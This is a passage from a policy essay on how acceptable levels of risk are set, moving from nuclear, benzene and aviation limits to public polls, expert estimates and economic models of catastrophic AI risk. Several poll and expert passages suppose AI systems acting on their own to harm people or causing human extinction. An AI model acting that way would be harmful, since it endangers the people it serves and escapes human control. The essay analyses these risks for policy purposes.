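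Starr had tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a general method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), twelve years before he proposed limits for reactors. He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so that accident statistics would reveal its preferences. He estimated the risk of death per hour from activities such as skiing, driving, flying and using electricity. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities by what participants spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones by what they added to people's incomes.

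He drew three main conclusions. People accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. The risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. And people seem to judge other risks by comparing them with the risk of death from disease. If these conclusions held, a regulator could estimate the benefits of a new technology and read the permissible risk off a graph.

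The assumption that people accept the risks they live with is doubtful. Many asbestos workers in the 1940s did not know what the dust would do to them, and others knew but had no better job to go to, so their death rate is not evidence that they accepted the risk. A market or a legislature may also have left a risk in place because the people who faced it had little power. Starr's method would use such outcomes to set the standard for the next industry. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the statistical pattern depended heavily on how they handled the figures.

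In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues directly asked 76 people about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants came from a branch of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and included some members' husbands. Some rated the total benefit of each activity or technology to society, and others rated its risk. Everyone then judged whether its current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be. They could also answer that a higher risk would be acceptable.

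Participants thought most of the 30 activities were too dangerous, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had settled on acceptable levels of risk. They also saw little connection between an activity's current risks and its benefits. But once the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels participants called acceptable, the risks were higher for more beneficial activities. They also tolerated more risk when it was voluntary, as Starr had found, and when it was familiar, well understood or under their own control.

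The participants were not a sample of the public, and they could ask for more safety without giving anything up. They also had to invent a multiplier, and Slovic and others found that people construct preferences on the spot in this kind of task. A larger and better sample would fix only the first of these three problems.

The two methods give similar results about some of the things that make a risk less acceptable, so a regulator has good reason to be stricter about risks that people don't choose. They give different results about how much risk to allow. Starr's method tends to treat existing risks as acceptable, while the participants in the 1978 study wanted most of them reduced. In 1981 Starr argued that a power company might need more safety to protect its investment than the public demanded. Two years earlier, the owner of Three Mile Island had lost a reactor in an accident that killed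 nobody but frightened much of the country. A regulator would have had to decide which method to trust, and that decision would have largely determined the limit.

### The hard choice in the Benzene case

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the US Supreme Court considered who should decide how much risk was acceptable. Benzene is an industrial solvent that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It did not estimate how many lives this would save. It reasoned that no level was known to be safe and that the statute required it to protect workers "to the extent feasible".

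The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority read the statute as requiring OSHA to first show that the existing limit left a significant risk. To illustrate, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant.

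Justice William Rehnquist provided the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought the statute was unconstitutional because Congress had not decided whether to spend money to prevent deaths that might never happen. He called the phrase "to the extent feasible" a "legislative mirage" in which each member of Congress could see whatever he liked. He wrote that "the hard choices, and not the filling in of the blanks", must be made by elected representatives. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that Congress had made the choice by deciding to protect workers as far as industry could manage.

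Marshall's reply is reasonable if "feasible" means whatever an industry can afford without collapsing, as the Court largely held a year later. On that reading, Congress had chosen a trade-off but not a number. "Adequate protection" is harder to defend this way, because neither word indicates how much to give up for safety. Rehnquist's complaint therefore fits the NRC better than it fits OSHA, the agency he was writing about. OSHA also answers, through the labor secretary, to a president whom voters can remove, whereas Congress designed the NRC to resist presidential control.

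OSHA issued the same limit again in 1987, this time with risk estimates. It calculated that exposure over a working life would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and 10 at the new one. OSHA has since treated Justice Stevens's figure of 1 in 1,000 as a benchmark for significant risk, although he offered it as an illustration rather than a rule, and neither Congress nor the public chose it.

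Legislators can set acceptable levels of risk themselves. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, which in effect set the acceptable risk at zero. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, so the ban came to cover risks that hardly anyone worried about, and in 1996 Congress replaced it for pesticide residues. In its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress made a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million the threshold above which the Environmental Protection Agency must consider tightening its standards for toxic pollutants. These numbers are crude, but voters know that Congress is responsible for them. The Supreme Court has never adopted Rehnquist's position that Congress must make such choices itself, and in 2025 it rejected a similar challenge to a telecommunications law by six votes to three.

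### Acceptance after the fact

Many of these limits have lasted for decades. HSE extended its nuclear framework to all the risks it regulates. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, still treats tolerability as central to its decisions. The NRC's 0.1% figure is 40 years old. If the public has come to accept these limits, it may matter little that nobody agreed to them beforehand.

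Aviation is the best case for this view. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push their noses down. Investigators and legislators criticized Boeing's safety analysis and the regulator's willingness to rely on the company. Congress changed how the regulator certifies aircraft but did not question the one-in-a-billion standard. People angry about the crashes wanted Boeing to meet that standard. Passengers can also judge the results, since they hear about every major crash and can refuse to fly.

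The evidence from nuclear power is weaker. Gallup found that 44% of Americans favoured it in 2016 and 61% in 2025, though the safety goals had not changed. Opinion evidently responds to other things, such as energy prices and climate change, and few of the people polled had probably heard of the 0.1% goal.

Some communities refused nuclear plants when they could, even if federal regulators found the plants safe enough. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island was nearly complete in 1983 when the county government decided that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. New York's governor sided with the county. The NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

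Recent critics have instead objected that the rules demand too much. In 2025 Britain's government-appointed Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce heard that many saw the system as slow, inefficient and costly. Most of the organisations it consulted also stressed their trust in the regulators, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, accepted all 47 recommendations in the taskforce's final report and complained of "pointless gold-plating", according to the British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear*. Campaign groups then asked the energy department for assurances about dilution of the safety rules, according to the department's minutes (DESNZ, 2026). In the United States, President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reconsider its principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

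These disputes show that the trade-off between safety and cost was never settled. It attracted little attention while governments were building few reactors, and became a political question again once they wanted more. The disputes don't prove that the public rejects the old limits, since most of the people involved work in the industry, in government or in campaign groups.

Acceptance of a rule can be better evidence than a poll taken in advance, because people who have lived with the rule know more about the burdens it places on them. But there are two reasons not to let later acceptance replace the agreement that Tucker wants at the outset. First, an agency that sets a limit helps to shape what people regard as normal, and companies then build plants that are expensive to close. Second, silence counts as acceptance only if people know roughly what they are accepting and have some way to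 refuse it. Dutch flood standards come close to meeting that test because parliament has debated and revised them, but HSE's limits, which drew only 24 replies, do not.

People may not be able to tell from experience how much risk of a rare disaster they have accepted. Since 1986 the United States has operated about 100 reactors without a large release of radioactive material. If the true risk were one in a million per reactor-year, the level the NRC proposed, the chance of no large release in 40 years would be over 99%, and it would still be about 67% if the risk were 100 times higher.

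## What the public says about catastrophic AI risk

Most evidence about public attitudes to catastrophic AI risk comes from polls. Large majorities in several countries want strict rules for AI, and most Americans want it to develop more slowly. Most people also put safety ahead of innovation when pollsters make them choose, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Pollsters have rarely asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept. In one Australian survey that came close to asking this, respondents were evenly split.

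### Slower and safer

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 91% considered it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. When asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% against.

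Other American polls from that month had similar results. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

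The 73% figure may include people who are somewhat concerned about a catastrophe but think it very unlikely, because Quinnipiac's interviewers asked about systems that "could potentially" threaten human survival. When The Argument, an American online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters in mid-2026 whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, 27% said it was (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Those concerns could lead an agency to quite different priorities.

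Evidence from other countries is similar. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On average, respondents in each country agreed that AI requires regulation, most strongly in China, Britain and the United States and least strongly in India and South Africa. Most of the survey concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it is weaker evidence of public views on human extinction. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that about eight in ten people in a 2024 Australian survey wanted preventing human extinction from AI to be a global priority. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain after a week of public warnings.

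Advocacy groups commissioned some of the most widely quoted polls, and their wording needs checking. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), for the American campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Unsurprisingly, 63% said yes and 17% said no. YouGov took more care in 2023. It revised an earlier question to ask people first how likely AI was to end humanity, alongside eight other possible causes, and then asked only those who did not call it impossible how concerned they were.

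Campaigners can also exaggerate when they summarise results. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reported that "most" of the Australians it polled thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, but the figure was 46%. Even so, advocacy polls rarely contradict independent ones on the direction of policy. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that American voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. That finding is plausible given Quinnipiac's 86%.

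People are less sure who should be in charge. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party over the other. None of these questions was about whether a regulator should be free from the control of elected politicians, so the answers don't establish that people want an independent agency. The "independent" standards that Quinnipiac asked about were for companies to meet, and respondents may have meant only that companies should not write them.

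### Across parties and over time

Americans divide less along party lines on AI than on most other issues. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of polarisation "particularly striking". AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI. They differ more over the speed of AI, which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans consider too fast. The AI Policy Institute called party differences negligible, which is truer of its own questions about safety standards than of AP-NORC's question about pace. Across the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, left-right ideology made no significant difference to support for regulation.

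This agreement could be fragile. President Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage, and Zaller's work suggests that presidents can lead their own supporters on major issues. If the parties took clearer and more opposed positions on AI, voters might follow them. The 22-point gap over speed may be an early sign of this, or it may only reflect a long-standing difference over regulating business.

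Pollsters have few long-running questions about AI catastrophe. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message survey of 3,543 Australian adults, found that 25% saw a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. The share who thought AI created more problems than it solved rose from 57% to 65% over the same two years.

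Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI in general improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that Americans were also using AI more. The 11-point rise is large by the standard of the repeated policy questions that Page and Shapiro collected.

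The figure was 53% in September, almost the same as in March, so the prominent warnings about rogue AI agents before the poll did not push it up.

The public comes close to a settled preference on the direction of AI policy. Majorities in both American parties and in several other countries want tighter control of AI, and no independent poll has found a majority for looser control. The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only three years, and hardly anyone has had to live with strict limits on AI in that time.

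### A danger few people vote on

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but left it out of their top two. They made up about nine in ten of the voters who held that view.

The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" is unfair, because each voter could list only two concerns, and rent and hospital bills are due now. But their answers do suggest that many people have not thought much about the subject. Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Voters in his own poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but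 not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two where AI is already most common.

Earlier surveys also found little everyday concern. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the policy think tank Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to name, without a list to choose from, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Only 9% named AI, while 58% named climate change and 42% named nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. In the United States in 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about extinction will not produce the public movement that AI safety needs, although it aims to find messages that will.

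Voters can have settled preferences about issues they don't consider urgent. Hardly any voters rank aircraft safety among their top two issues either. But passengers already pay for aviation standards in their fares, while voters who give AI little thought have probably not considered what they would give up under strict limits on it.

### What people would give up

The 86% support for standards in Quinnipiac's poll is weak evidence that the public would accept a trade-off. Quinnipiac told respondents that standards might slow AI development, but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and for them a slowdown is a benefit. A harder question would say that standards might delay something they want, such as a cure for a disease.

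Quinnipiac also gave people four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Slowing down is therefore the middle position, and it would probably beat stopping in a vote, since few of the 23% who chose the other two options or gave no answer are likely to prefer a halt. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

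Slowing down can mean a delay of three months or ten years. People who would stop may also want different things. Quinnipiac's option of a halt "until their safety can be evaluated" sounds temporary, and people may have very different ideas of how long an evaluation takes. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) offered respondents an "indefinite pause" as the strictest option, which someone could reasonably reject while choosing the Quinnipiac option.

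A Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred the careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). When AP-NORC let people rate each aim separately, about half called technological innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Because people could rate every aim as important, the AP-NORC answers do not show which aims they would give up for others.

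Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is a better test because it hid the trade-off between safety and innovation among other choices. In their conjoint experiment, people chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in several features at once, which let the researchers calculate how much each feature affected the choice. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and set either national or international rules. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation.

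That average includes pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. If the researchers combined the features at random, respondents chose safety over innovation in a little over 60% of the pairs that offered one against the other. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than Quinnipiac's 86%. Part of the gap probably comes from inattentive respondents, whose random choices pull the result towards 50%. The rest may come from the wording, since these proposals presented innovation as a competing policy goal, while Quinnipiac mentioned only a slower pace.

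People in Britain, Germany and the United States favoured safety most strongly. The preference was modest in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People with high incomes, university-level education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. An independent agency would recruit most of its officials from that group, so without a clear instruction they might give safety less weight than the public would.

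A 2025 Australian survey of 933 people included the most specific trade-off. Noetel (2026), who ran the survey with colleagues, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. When asked whether the government should put managing risks or driving innovation first, 72% chose managing risks. Noetel argues for stricter regulation in the article and does not give the exact survey questions.

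| Survey | What people weighed against safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balara, US voters, December 2025 | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% for safety standards, 9% against |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, seven countries, December 2025 | Innovation as the aim of regulation | Roughly 60% for safety in direct contests |
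| Noetel, Australian adults, 2025 | A ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% for the delay |

Even a 50-year delay had majority support in Noetel's survey. Many of those respondents would not live to see the benefits of AI after such a delay. They may care deeply about later generations, or they may doubt that AI will bring them much. They may also have thought of both ten years and 50 years simply as "a long time". A researcher on the 2024 Australian survey admitted to not knowing whether people would have answered differently if they had seen more clearly what they would lose.

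Most people in most of these countries would give up some innovation for safety, but they have not settled how much. The majority ranges from about 60% to 86%, and the larger figures come from questions where the sacrifice was vague or, for many people, not a sacrifice.

### Estimates of the risk are not limits on it

Several surveys have asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was around 1%, while the median was 15% and the mean 26%. These figures measure how much risk people expect, not how much they accept. Of two people who put the risk at 15%, one may want AI banned for that reason, while the other may think the risk worth taking because he hopes AI will cure his illness.

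Two people may instead both refuse any risk above 1% but disagree about whether to halt AI, because one puts the risk at 0.5% and the other at 15%. Better information could resolve their disagreement, but it would not resolve the one between the woman and her neighbour, who agree about the danger and want different things.

People's estimates of the danger can change within about an hour. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event that March. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would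 cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up only one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Most of the movement came from people who knew less about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

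The audience was not typical, even of Harvard. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute. People who attend a talk with that title are probably worried already. They also heard one main speaker, who co-wrote the study, and may have felt some pressure to agree with him. The second survey came straight after the event, so the new estimates may not have lasted.

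Among the study's participants, who were already worried, newcomers changed their estimates of the danger more easily than the well informed did. Most of the general public are newcomers, so a limit that depended on the public's own estimate could change with the next popular book. Support for making the risk a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, although it had little room to rise further.

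### What risk would people accept?

Noetel's survey comes closest to measuring how much catastrophic risk the public would accept. Half of the Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. Noetel gives biological weapons and nuclear strikes as examples of catastrophe but does not define the term, so respondents may have imagined anything from a terrible war to human extinction.

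The result suggests that the public is deeply divided. A referendum on a 1% limit on these terms could go either way. The result also does little to help a regulator set any other limit. Those who refused a 1% risk might accept 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million, or no risk at all, and some of the others might accept 5%. The benefits in the question were also enormous. Presumably far fewer people would accept a 1% risk for faster software and cheaper customer service.

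In the same survey, 94% of respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which implies a much stricter limit than the previous figure. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide. If AI could kill people only through a catastrophe that wiped out all 8 billion of us, that catastrophe would have to happen no more than once in about 53 million years to keep the average to 150 deaths a year. A 1% risk spread over a century is 1 in 10,000 a year, more than 5,000 times that limit.

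If everyone answered both questions, at least four in ten people wanted AI to be as safe as flying and yet did not rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe. These answers may be consistent, since people might want everyday AI to be as safe as an airliner and still accept a larger risk for a much larger benefit. But Slovic's research suggests another explanation, that many of them had no limit in mind and constructed one to suit each question. A survey could help distinguish these explanations by asking about several levels of risk over a stated period, with the same benefits each time, and repeating the questions after people had heard arguments on both sides.

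There is no good evidence that any public has agreed on an acceptable level of catastrophic AI risk, and the little evidence available suggests disagreement. An agency that took its mandate from the Australian survey could justify a limit so strict that it might halt advanced AI altogether. It could also cite the half of respondents who did not reject a 1% risk to justify letting development continue at a level of danger that no nuclear regulator would consider.

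## Whether experts can supply an acceptable level of AI risk

If voters have not agreed on how much AI risk to accept, a legislature could ask experts to choose a limit. Experts know more than voters about AI, disasters and weighing costs against benefits. But a limit depends on both the size of the risk and how much risk the benefits are worth. Experts who agreed on the size of the risk could still disagree about how much to accept, just as members of the public can.

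### Experts' estimates of the danger

Experts do not agree even on the size of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put researchers' odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Some company heads give similar figures. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reports 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios.

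Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Field also surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.6 on that last statement and people in industry 3.6, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An expert panel's estimate would therefore depend on who sat on it.

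The answers fell into two clusters. Experts who expect AI to remain a tool that people can switch off tended to want human-level AI sooner, while those who expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own wanted more caution. If these beliefs explain the preferences, better evidence about how AI behaves would also reduce the disagreement about how fast to build it. But some people may believe AI is safe because they want it soon. Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about safety research, though worried people have more reason to read it. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so the group averages are rough.

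Estimates also depend on what governments do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. These figures are assumptions for a worked example, but they illustrate why one expert can honestly give two different estimates. A legislature would need to know which policies an estimate assumes before comparing it with a limit.

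### How much risk is growth worth?

Suppose experts did agree on the danger. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how much risk society should then accept. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the risk figures "completely made up". Society chooses the number of years, T, that maximises expected well-being:

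e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ × v is no more than g, where δ is the yearly risk of death from AI, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and g is the growth rate. In the United States, v is about 6, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, an extra year of AI brings growth worth 10% of a year's consumption, which is more than the expected loss of 6%.

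People should accept that bargain at first. As they get richer, however, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop once v reaches g/δ, which is 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2 or 3, each doubling adds much less than the one before.

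| Risk aversion | Value of a year of life at c times today's consumption | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Extinction risk accepted at 0.5% a year | At 1% a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 50% | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 5% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 3% | 2% | 0 |

Jones reports results for yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, and the same formula gives results for 0.5%. At 1%, a society with log utility should use AI until people are 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 3, it should stop in less than two and a half years, when people are 27% richer. Both answers assume the same facts about AI. But halving the yearly risk to 0.5% barely changes the total risk that a society with a risk aversion of 3 should accept.

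If the yearly risk exceeds about 1.7%, g/δ is below 6 and all three societies should stop at once, so the facts are enough to settle the matter. But that cut-off depends on the value of life today, which also varies with taste and income. If everyone has a risk aversion of 2, people with half the average consumption should want AI for about 11 years, accepting an 11% risk of extinction. People with twice the average should want to stop immediately. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble on higher living standards, so an expert who used the average would be choosing between the interests of rich and poor.

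Economists might reply that they can measure these tastes, which are facts about people. They usually infer the value of life from small risks, such as from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. Applying the result to extinction assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones makes that assumption and admits that many people would reject it.

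### Longer lives and later generations

Jones's second model treats AI as a one-time gamble and calculates the highest risk of extinction worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, and cures for diseases may halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | Highest risk worth taking for faster growth | Highest risk if AI also halves the death rate |
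|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

For cautious people, longer life is a much better reason than wealth to accept the risk from AI. At a risk aversion of 2, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would improve a year of life by only a sixth. The gain from extra years of life has no such limit. Whether AI would halve the death rate is a factual question, and it matters more in this model than whether risk aversion is 2 or 3.

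Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones considers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite. At a risk aversion of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, since extinction would destroy more of what society values. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever and each additional person counts as a benefit in the model. Someone who thinks creating extra happy people is no reason to endanger existing ones would reject that result, and medical research could not show that she was wrong.

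Jones does not offer any of these figures as a limit for regulators. His models compare using AI with not using it, and he notes that it may be best to delay using AI until safety research has made it less dangerous.

### What experts think about setting limits

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society how to set limits for AI. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

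| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| The public should provide input | 0.66 |
| Risk limits should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk limits should rest on those of other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk limits should rest on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk limits should rest on the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
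| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single limit for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Despite the −0.67, experts wanted several limits, including different ones for different kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic damage. They agreed much less about how to set them. Basing limits on expert opinion, other industries or cost-benefit analysis scored almost the same, all between neutral and "somewhat agree", although the three methods could produce very different limits. The survey did not ask anyone to propose a specific limit.

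The statement on expert opinion proposed surveys of the risk level "that a diverse set of experts considers to be acceptable", so respondents' answers show only mild support for basing limits on their own values. They more strongly favoured panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected. The near-zero score for daily life concerns the risks people seem to accept in activities such as driving, so it is little evidence of how respondents view asking people directly what they would accept.

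Respondents still gave the public the lowest score of six groups that might provide input, below academics (1.43) and even AI companies (1.12). Some warned that people without technical knowledge might have little to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public how likely an AI is to help someone build a biological weapon. But a degree in computer science does not help anyone judge how much danger a longer life would be worth, so a lack of technical knowledge does not justify ignoring the public's views on that question.

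More than half of the experts invited did not take part, and many of those who did belonged to a network that already advises the OECD on AI policy. The results are therefore better evidence of what AI policy specialists think than of what experts in general think.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define limits on risk. They compare regulators with companies, which profit from AI while other people bear much of the danger. This comparison does not show that an independent regulator has a better claim than a parliament to set those limits. Koessler et al. also call for a discussion of what level of risk society will accept.

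### Numbers borrowed from other industries

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, proposes a number for acceptable extinction risk in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. If an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, he argues, an acceptable chance of extinction is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That ratio is consistent with a 10% chance of extinction over a century, or about 0.1% a year.

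Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is about a million times lower than the yearly risk that even the most cautious society in Jones's first model accepts for two years. In that model, a society that turned down 10% growth to avoid a risk that small would have to value a year of life at about $400 billion. Russell must therefore expect much smaller benefits, think society can get them later at less risk, give far more weight to future people, or believe that no company may impose such a risk at all. Each of these views is defensible, but the comparison with reactors does not establish any of them. PC Gamer quotes him describing 1 in 100 million as roughly what "the human race would accept as reasonable". That is a claim about public opinion, and polls have not found such agreement.

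*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also draws on nuclear power, but cites a limit of one large core meltdown in 10,000 years, a figure that American regulators left out of their 1986 policy. It would have the board of a proposed central project set the AI limit. The two proposals start from nuclear figures that differ by a factor of 1,000.

There is still a reasonable case for borrowing risk limits from other industries. A government that closes a chemical plant for exposing its neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death should be able to explain why it lets an AI company expose them to a greater risk. An existing limit is also harder for a company to tailor to its own product. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and many now set the limit for any one person at a 1 in a million yearly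 risk of death.

The agreement ends when many people may die at once. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. None of these rules was meant for anything close to extinction. If the Dutch rules were applied to it anyway, the limit for individuals would allow extinction once in a million years, since everyone would die together. The guide value for large accidents, extended to 8 billion deaths, would allow it less than once in 60 billion trillion years.

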